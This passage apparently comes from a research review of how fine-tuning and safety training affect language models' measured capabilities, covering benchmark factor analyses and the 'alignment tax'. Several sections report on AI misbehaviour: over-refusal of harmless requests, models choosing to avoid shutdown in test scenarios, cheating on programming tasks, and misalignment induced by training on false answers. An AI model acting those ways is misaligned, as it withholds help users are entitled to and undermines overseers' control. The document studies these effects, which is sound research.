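Most later studies found one factor that dwarfs the rest. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reported an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in humans. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the largest sample and also describes an earlier analysis by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues from 2024. The most recent results come from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded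 Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and from Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33 (the next two: 31 and 17) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75 |
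| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79 |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Kearns's is a share of the variance that his five factors explain together, while Ruan and Zhu used principal components, which don't separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. The agreement among the five studies is also weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. The two most recent studies took their scores from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, and the three before them relied mainly on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

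The first study's results differ from the rest partly because it used different tests. Four of Burnell and colleagues' tasks measured how well a model handles language itself, mostly by having it predict the next token, and these formed the language-modelling factor. The later studies used question-answering and work tasks, so they could not have found such a factor. This matters for fine-tuned models because text prediction is the ability that fine-tuning most reliably worsens.

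The number of factors a study finds also depends on its statistical rule for when to stop looking. Zhu cites a study of 60 models that found eight factors. Ilić and Gignac dropped some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, which probably made the general factor look a little stronger.

A strong factor can still miss some of what benchmarks measure. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either one factor or three. On four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, three factors predicted slightly better, reducing squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. One factor predicted better when he used methods based on decision trees, but these were less accurate overall. Under the more accurate methods, three factors had the same advantage on the other eight benchmarks.

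### What the factor stands for

A factor summarises how the models in a sample differ, and those differences may have a mundane source. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In his data, the logarithm of the number of parameters explains 47 percent of the variation in the factor. When he removed the effect of size from each test, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu studied newer models, whose developers often keep the size secret, and found that the release date explains 50 percent of the variation in his factor. Removing the date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. (He had predicted in advance a drop of at least 15 points, and reported the 14.9 as a failed prediction.)

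Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, because a model of the data that includes size no longer has one dominant factor. His figures don't quite support this, because he also put the scores on a different scale, one that allows for guessing and for the limits at 0 and 100 percent. The change of scale was enough to break up the dominant factor. With the new scale alone, the largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 percent, and adding size changed these only to 41, 36 and 14.

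The factor could be a real ability even if it is linked to model size. Larger models may be more capable in general, in which case size is a cause of the ability rather than a rival explanation. But the link matters for the question about fine-tuning, because fine-tuning normally doesn't change the number of parameters.

### Whether tuning moves the factor

Models that are good at mathematics are usually good at French too, but training a model on mathematics may still make its French worse. A pattern across individuals needn't hold within any one of them. For example, people who type fast tend to make few mistakes, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but a typist who forces herself to type faster makes more mistakes.

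By the equation above, fine-tuning changes a model's score on test $i$ by

$$\Delta x_i=\lambda_i\,\Delta g+\Delta e_i$$

The factor analyses show that $g$ varies a lot between models, but not that fine-tuning changes it much. They also allow for sizeable changes in $e$. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 points. The general factor left 34 percent of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 12 points, so a model could lose 12 points on one test without looking unusual.

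The equation also provides a way to test for a general loss. If fine-tuning lowers $g$ and does nothing else, every score falls in proportion to its test's loading. A researcher could collect a few hundred pairs of base and tuned models, calculate each pair's change in score on every test, and run the factor analysis on the changes. If models that lose on one test tend to lose on the others too, fine-tuning has a general effect. The studies in the table analysed scores rather than changes, so they can't be used to tell whether it does.

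Burnell and colleagues come closest, because their sample includes GPT-3 models and instruction-tuned versions of the same size. Their paper lists each model's position on the three factors, and the changes below are the differences between the original and tuned models' positions. A difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation among the 29 models.

| Parameters, billions | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
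|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | +0.20 | −3.49 | +0.03 |
| 6.7 | +0.18 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
| 13 | +0.15 | −1.09 | −0.05 |
| 175 | +0.35 | +0.32 | +3.13 |

In the three smaller models, language modelling fell sharply while comprehension rose slightly. Reasoning hardly changed, but it was already near the bottom of the sample before tuning, so it had little room to fall. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the smallest models may be too small to fine-tune without disrupting what they have learned. The rise in comprehension doesn't fit a general disruption, though, and language modelling may have fallen mainly because the tuned models stopped writing like the web.

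The last row needs more caution. OpenAI's documentation at the time described the tuned model, text-davinci-002, as built on a newer base model, so part of the large gain in reasoning probably comes from the newer base. Burnell and colleagues report that, overall, instruction-tuned models reason better (a correlation of 0.44) and model language worse (−0.50), but they compared models from different companies, and the tuned ones also differed in more than their tuning.

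Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make a cleaner comparison, though a very small one, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave base and tuned Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, two tasks in which a small word depends on a later one. In the first, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In the second, it reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 left, and must choose between "is" and "are" before it writes how many remain.

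Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions correctly produced "an" slightly more often than the tuned versions did. On the second task, the tuned models were clearly better, and only they eventually learned to produce "is" reliably. The base models could do the subtraction, since they wrote the right number even after the wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen think each version did better on the task closer to its training, since choosing an article resembles ordinary text, while the second task involves arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning. Two tasks are too few to confirm that explanation, but neither version was better on both.

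Among the pairs that Harmon and colleagues tested, instruction tuning also consistently raised scores in multiple-choice mathematics and consistently lowered them in the small "culture" group. A shift in one general factor can't consistently raise scores on one kind of test and lower them on another unless one of the loadings is negative, and in the leaderboard studies nearly all tests correlate positively. Fine-tuned models seem more often to resemble model B than model A.

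### What a capabilities index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, turns scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, comes from the theory of exams. It assumes that model $m$ scores

$$s_{mb}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

on benchmark $b$. Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all the known scores best.

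Unlike an average, this method doesn't require every model to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. A model that scores 40 percent on a hard benchmark can rank above one that scores 80 percent on an easy one. By Zhu's count, the method placed 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks.

The five tasks illustrate this drawback for a fine-tuned model. Inverting the S-curve turns a score $s$ into $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, called the log odds. Suppose all five tasks have the same slope, set to 1, and their difficulties are fixed so that the base model fits exactly. If each tuned model's capability is the value that fits its average log odds, A's has fallen by 0.138 and B's by 0.135, so the index would show almost the same small loss for both.

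The difference between A and B shows only in how well the index fits their scores. Given its new index, A should score 77.7 on general knowledge, and it scores 77. B should score about 78, but it scores 55. Anyone who uses the index as evidence of a general loss should therefore report the misfit too. If the index falls but still fits well on many benchmarks, that would be decent evidence that the model had become worse across the board, at least at the kind of thing benchmarks test. If the index falls and fits badly, the model's relative strengths have changed.

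*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that one number can't describe a model fully. It cites an analysis of nearly the same data in which two components explained most of the variance. The first roughly matched the capability score. The second was "Claudiness", a profile of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics that is common among Anthropic's Claude models. Fine-tuning could shift a model substantially along a component like the second without changing its capability score.

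### Every possible environment

All the measures so far depend on a list of tests that people chose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. The definition covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and it fixes the weights in advance:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

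The agent is $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is its expected total reward in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one whose program is 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much.

If a fine-tuned model did worse in every environment, this measure would rank it lower, as any weighted average would. For a model like B, the ranking depends on whether its gains are in simpler environments than its losses. Nobody can work that out exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The shortest program's length also depends on the programming language. Suppose the shortest simulation of a mathematics exam takes 1,000 bits in one language and 1,010 in another, and the lengths are swapped for a French exam. Then mathematics counts 1,024 times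 as much as French in the first language and the reverse is true in the second, so model B would gain overall in one language and lose in the other.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal. The principle is a strange guide to which abilities matter. It may help an agent that knows nothing decide which world to expect, but the translation agency already knows which world it is in. Anything that involves French needs a long program to simulate, so its weight is practically zero. Fine-tuning could therefore erase a model's French with almost no effect on $\Upsilon$. The definition is better suited to comparing idealised learning machines than to deciding whether an earlier version of a chatbot was better.

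### The ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring intelligence by skill at all. A developer can buy nearly any level of skill at a given task with enough training data, so a high score may say more about the data than about the system. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averaging and weighting in his full formula, a task that the system has learned contributes

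$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

The numerator measures how much the test situations differ from the ones the system practised on. Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the information it took in while learning. If two systems reach the same score, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

By this standard, B's intelligence depends on how much practice it would need to learn its next skill, and we can learn very little about that from its test scores. If B needed a million worked solutions to improve at mathematics, the improvement doesn't show that it became more intelligent. B could also have lost some of its French without becoming less intelligent, just as a person who has forgotten her French may still learn Italian quickly.

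Chollet's quantities also rest on program length, so nobody can calculate them exactly. A language model's priors are especially hard to determine, because it was trained on trillions of tokens and some of them may describe the supposedly new task. Chollet published a set of coloured-grid puzzles as a practical test. Each puzzle follows its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples. But developers can train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles, and then the score again reflects experience that the test doesn't count. Most customers also pay for skill, and the agency wants good French now, regardless of how much practice it took.

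### Whether a tuned model learns more slowly

A developer can still roughly measure learning speed by counting how many examples a model needs to reach a given score. If the base model needs 200 examples to reach 80 percent in an obscure programming language and a tuned version needs 400, the tuned version is a worse starting point for further training, even if the two score equally on all five of the earlier tasks.

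For a fair comparison, the language should be new to both models, and both should train on the same examples. Each should use the learning rate that suits it, since a single rate might favour one of them. The experimenter should record the whole learning curve, not just the end point, because a model that starts at 60 percent will reach 80 sooner than one that starts at 20, even if it learns no faster. Retesting old abilities afterwards helps show whether one model learned quickly by overwriting more of what it knew.

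There is good evidence that neural networks can lose the ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that standard networks trained on a long sequence of tasks gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small share of the least-used units prevented this. But these networks were much smaller than language models and switched tasks far more times than a language model does in a typical series of fine-tuning stages. The result therefore shows that the loss is possible, but is weaker evidence about the effect of one round of instruction tuning.

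Long pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After instruction tuning, the longer-trained version scored over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. They attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model is pretrained, the more a given change to its weights damages it, whether the change comes from fine-tuning or something else.

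This isn't quite loss of plasticity, because the model may learn the new task well and score worse because the learning destroys other abilities. The effect is also one of pretraining on the first round of tuning, not of the first round on the second. Still, it clearly shows that more training, which normally improves a base model, can make it a worse starting point. Marek and colleagues saw something similar when their heavily pretrained small model could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A developer who chose between base models by their test scores alone could easily pick the one that does worse after fine-tuning.

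Reinforcement learning may be the stage most affected by earlier tuning, because it needs attempts that differ in their results. Earlier training that makes answers less varied could therefore slow it, even if that training raised the score. This would fit the result in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, where reinforcement learning raised the score over many attempts only when no imitation stage came before it.

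Users who can't retrain a model can still teach it something by putting examples in the prompt. To test whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's ability to learn this way, one can invent a simple code or grammar and plot each model's accuracy with 0, 5 and 50 solved examples. The task needs to be new to the model because examples of a familiar task may only show it what an answer should look like, as they probably did in Munjal and colleagues' test of school mathematics.

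## What training for helpfulness and safety has cost

People argue most about the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a helpful and safe assistant. Developers have measured its effect on test scores since 2021, and they call any loss an alignment tax. The measured losses range from zero to more than ten points on a single test, and some models scored higher afterwards. Most of these studies only compared scores and didn't try to restore the missing ability, so their results can't show whether it was lost or just hidden.

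### The first measurements

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk for the disadvantages of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, including delay, extra engineering work and lost performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic narrowed the term to measurable losses in performance. They made models behave like a polite assistant, mainly by placing sample conversations before each question, and reported that this barely lowered large models' scores on standard tests.

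The losses that made the term well known came from InstructGPT in 2022. After reward training, OpenAI's GPT-3 did worse at reading comprehension, at choosing how a passage continues and at translating French into English. Long Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing pretraining text back in, so that training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}[\ln \pi(z)]$$

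The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text $z$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding this term worked better than raising $\beta$, though some losses in reading and translation remained. Because the term prevents damage during training, its success doesn't show whether the abilities had disappeared from the models trained without it.

Later in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of many sizes on human preferences. The small models got worse on most tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better than before when the prompt contained no solved examples and about as well as before when it did. Since solved examples mostly help a base model with the format, the training probably made the large models' existing knowledge easier to elicit without adding to it.

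GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent on multiple-choice exam questions before preference training and 74.0 percent after it, according to OpenAI's report on the model (2023). The training damaged the model's calibration, as described earlier, but did not lower its average accuracy on these questions. Many individual answers could still have changed from right to wrong, offset by others that changed from wrong to right.

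In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Yong Lin and colleagues tried an unusually simple remedy, which was to average the weights from before and after training:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

They found that this balanced reward and old abilities better than the other remedies they tested, and that using different values of $\alpha$ for different layers improved the balance further. The method partly reverses the weight change. As with other reversals, its success is weak evidence that the tuned model still had the old abilities, because the average includes some of the original weights.

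### Results from reasoning models and from pretraining

In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues took models that write out long reasoning before they answer and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The training made the models safer but less accurate on mathematics and science. The loss was larger when the refusals in the training examples came after almost no reasoning than when they came after long reasoning. The experiment establishes only a drop in score, so the models may have picked up a habit of reasoning briefly, which a different prompt or a little retraining might undo.

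A developer can also add safety material before fine-tuning begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, the text included synthetic documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice, such as whether to avoid being shut down, and behaves well. One model saw these documents throughout this training, and they made up about 1 percent of its text. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning. When a system prompt asked for good behaviour, the model trained without the documents still chose the misaligned option in 34 percent of test scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model that saw them throughout.

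| Score, percent | No added documents | Added throughout | Added late | Added at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
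| CUTE (letters within words) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues report an average loss of 2 to 4 points and call it minimal. That is a fair summary, but some individual losses are large. The PIQA score fell from 66 to 55 percent. Each PIQA question has two options, so guessing scores 50 percent, and the fall removed about two thirds of the score above chance. They also write that MMLU stayed largely consistent, although it fell by 6 points in both models that received the documents late.

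Some of this difference may be accidental. Each run took about 20,000 GPU hours, too many for the team to train several models of each kind. A model with no added documents, whose pretraining text was filtered to remove most discussion of AI, also averaged a point below the ordinary one. The developers of the web text had also tuned their selection on four of these seven benchmarks, so almost any change to the mixture might lower those scores.

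The model that saw the documents throughout never had an earlier version with better scores, so it can't have lost or hidden an earlier ability. At worst, it learned less than it would have from ordinary text.

### A comparison with equal training

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used synthetic conversations for 5 percent of the data in a reinforcement learning run at OpenAI. The conversations covered health, law, business and nine other fields, and the training rewarded the model for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a second model from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing, on the standard data alone. The first model did better than the second on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and public benefit, which include tests for deception and for cheating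 on programming tasks.

| Score, percent | Standard data only | With 5 percent new data | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

None of the four scores fell, and two rose by more than chance would explain. But the interval for instruction following is wide enough to allow for a loss of 3.5 points, about a fifth of the other model's score.

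The result shows that swapping in this safety data did not lower performance on these tests, which is what a developer choosing between two training mixtures needs to know. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning as a whole lowered performance, because both models had been through it. If that stage had damaged their translation equally, for instance, the comparison would show no difference. Detecting such damage would require comparing one model before and after training.

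It is also unclear why rewards for honesty and caution would make a model better at repairing software. The gain may be real, but a second pair of training runs could give a different figure, and an interval based on the test questions doesn't include variation between training runs.

### What an equal-weight average hides

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measured a more ordinary case. They started from two models that could already follow instructions and trained them further on the human preferences that Bai and colleagues had published. Their method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. They define general capability as the plain average over $K$ benchmarks, and forgetting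 as the fall in that average:

$$C(\pi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi), \qquad F = C(\pi_{\text{ref}})-C(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $c_k$ is the score on benchmark $k$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model after it. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on helpfulness preferences.

| Score, percent | Before | All the data | Random 5 percent | Selected 5 percent |
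|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Average | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| Agreement with human preferences | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

With all the data, the average loss $F$ is 5.35 points, but instruction following lost 9.9 points and school mathematics 8.6, while the other three tests lost between 2 and 4. Someone who needs answers in a strict format would see a much larger drop than the average, and someone who asks multiple-choice science questions might hardly notice one.

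With a random 5 percent of the data, $F$ drops to 2.09, and 70 percent of that comes from HumanEval, where the trained model solved 12 fewer of the 164 problems. Scores on the other four tests each fell by less than 2 points. HumanEval gets the same weight as MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, so one HumanEval problem counts as much as about 85 MMLU questions.

The way Kim and colleagues scored the tests may explain part of the pattern. For MMLU and ARC-Challenge, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options. On the other three tests, the model had to write out its answer, and those scores fell more. Some of the loss may therefore come from how the trained model writes. If so, showing it a few solved examples might restore the scores. Without such a test, we know only that the scores fell.

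The last column comes from a method for choosing the training pairs. Its most useful signal is how strongly the model already prefers one answer to the other:

$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $|y|$ the number of tokens. If $\Delta p$ is large and positive, the model already prefers the right answer, so training on the pair changes the weights and teaches little. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong habit. Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into fifths by a score based on $\Delta p$ and trained a model on each. The fifth with the smallest margins cost 0.08 points of general capability and the fifth with the largest cost 3.48, although the model learned less from it.

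Their full method also avoids pairs whose answers differ greatly in length and pairs whose wording resembles a sample of general test material. With 5 percent of the data, it reduced $F$ to 0.86 and still taught the model more about human preferences than the full set did. But the team used the same five benchmarks to choose the data and tune the settings, so the method may give less protection to abilities outside them, such as French.

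### Why the cost varies

Model size clearly matters in Bai and colleagues' results, but two models of similar size can differ a lot. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5.35 points and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 2.31 after training on the same preference data. The amount of data matters too, partly because more data means more training steps, which usually move the model further from the original.

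One experiment turned this distance into a dial. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, combined the raw token scores $h$ from before and after preference training:

$$h = \lambda\, h_{\text{after}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{before}}$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the original model, $\lambda=1$ gives the trained one, and $\lambda=2$ doubles the change from training. To save computing, the team kept the trained changes in one added layer. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 2, the average grade for Qwen2.5-7B's first reply in test conversations rose from 8.17 to 8.51 out of 10, but the average for its second reply fell from 7.53 to 5.58. The team calls this drop an alignment tax and attributes it to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations.

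The team's other results suggest that the damage comes from the added layer in this particular model, and not simply from the data or from how far the training went. Three other models trained on the same data showed no such steady fall. When the team combined two complete Qwen models at $\lambda=2$, without the added layer, the second reply got 8.28, the best grade for any version of that model.

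#### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than imitation because it keeps the model closer to the original. They measured the KL divergence between the tuned and original models on prompts from the new task. Models with a larger divergence had forgotten more, whichever method had been used to train them. At equal scores on the new task, reinforcement learning had usually produced a smaller divergence.

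A small example shows why. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time, gives a correct answer in its usual wording 40 percent of the time, and gives a correct answer in an unusual wording 10 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers. If it removes the wrong one and leaves the other two in their old proportions, they end up at 80 and 20 percent, and the divergence from the original is

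$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=\ln 2 = 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

If the model instead imitates a teacher who always uses the unusual wording, its answers are also all correct, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.30 nats, and the extra divergence doesn't raise the score. Imitation would do no worse than reinforcement learning if the teacher's examples used both wordings in the same proportions as the model. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in a toy problem, where imitating examples chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

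The later tests described above support only part of the claim. Reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation in one small Qwen model, but Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two, and Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that poorly chosen settings for imitation explain some of the gap.

If distance is the cause, limiting it should also help when a model is trained by imitation. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate long solutions to mathematics problems. Their method stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds the probability in a recent copy of the model by a set margin, typically 20 to 28 percent.

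| Score, percent | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 8.8 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary imitation | 22.1 | 23.0 | 54.4 |
| With the brake, copy never updated | 13.0 | 11.2 | 76.5 |
| With the brake, copy updated every 4 steps | 22.5 | 22.9 | 72.1 |

With a fixed copy, the model kept its ability to follow instructions but learned little mathematics. When the copy was instead updated during training, lagging behind the model, the model learned as much as under ordinary imitation and lost less than 2 points on IFEval. The order of training also mattered. When the team used a short phase of ordinary imitation before applying the constraint, the IFEval score ended at 55.1.

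This training was in mathematics, not safety, and the average is again misleading. Ordinary imitation lowered the average over seven tests outside mathematics by about 2 points, but without IFEval, the average of the other six rose by 1 point. The IFEval loss may partly reflect a habit of reasoning at length, which can easily break a rule about length or exceed the 4,096-token limit. But later reinforcement learning on mathematics did not restore the score.

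In a separate experiment on human preferences, the same team found that the brake also reduced the alignment tax. After both models had gone through direct preference optimisation, the one trained with the brake won 36.4 percent of comparisons on a test of preferred answers, against 26.5 percent for the one trained by ordinary imitation.

### Refusals

A model that refuses to answer a test question usually scores zero on it, even though, as with the earlier questions about solvents, the ability is usually only hidden. Developers want a model to refuse when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, but a refusal is a loss when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which tests for such unwanted refusals with 250 safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones.

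Jagadeesh and colleagues counted refusals separately. On the alignment tests, the model with the new data refused 23.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model with standard data. The largest rise, 33 points, came in tests about people who rely on the model emotionally, where holding back is sometimes right. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. If most of the additional refused requests were harmless, users lost a small amount of help that none of the four capability scores measures.

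More refusals could also make a model look better aligned than it is, because a model can pass many alignment tests by refusing to answer. The team checked for this by comparing the models only on questions that both answered. The model with the new data still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

### Capability checks in experiments on misalignment

Some researchers deliberately train models to behave badly so they can study how such behaviour arises. They also have to check for capability loss, because a model damaged by the training may give strange or harmful answers when it no longer understands the question, and a grader could mistake this for misalignment.

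In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on confident but false answers about harmless subjects such as arithmetic and cooking. As the false answers in mathematics became more absurd, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent. In a second experiment, they taught the model a single false fact, for example that the United Kingdom had voted to stay in the European Union in 2016. They trained the control model on the same questions with true answers.

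They checked capability for two of these facts. MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the misalignment. Instruction following was 5 to 8 points lower in the models trained on the false fact than in the controls. The controls also followed instructions less well than the original model, so comparing only with the original would have overstated the effect of the false fact.

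The remaining fall may be ordinary damage, or it may be part of the same change in behaviour, since a model trained to answer badly might also follow instructions badly. Each condition had only one training run, so it is also uncertain how closely further runs would reproduce the figure.

The same experiments include a clear case in which written answers alone would have wrongly suggested that a model had lost an ability. After training on false answers in mathematics, the model wrote wrong answers. But when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues presented similar questions as multiple choice, it still gave the true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

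### Whether the tax matters

The tax matters mainly because it affects which safety methods developers are willing to use. Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt a method if it is simple to add and reduces performance only slightly. Customers can compare coding scores before they buy a model, but they can rarely see how it would behave in a situation that rewards deception. A company that gives up 5 points on a popular benchmark for better behaviour may therefore lose sales to one that doesn't. Small losses can also add up, because developers usually apply several safety measures to the same model.

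Early results, however, already suggested that the gains from this training could outweigh the losses. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Few customers want a raw base model, so its scores are a poor measure of what a company gives up. In practice, the company chooses between an assistant with more safety training and one with less, and in the comparison at OpenAI, the extra safety data caused no measurable loss on four capability tests.

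There is fairly strong evidence that the alignment tax is avoidable for ordinary chat models. Selecting the preference data removed more than four fifths of the loss in Kim and colleagues' main example, and limiting imitation removed most of it in another. But these remedies were tested on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and OpenAI's result comes from testing its own method. Huang and colleagues' results also show that a loss that had become small in chat models can reappear when developers apply safety training to a new kind of model. Developers should therefore measure the tax again whenever the model or training method changes, and report the score on each test as well as the average.
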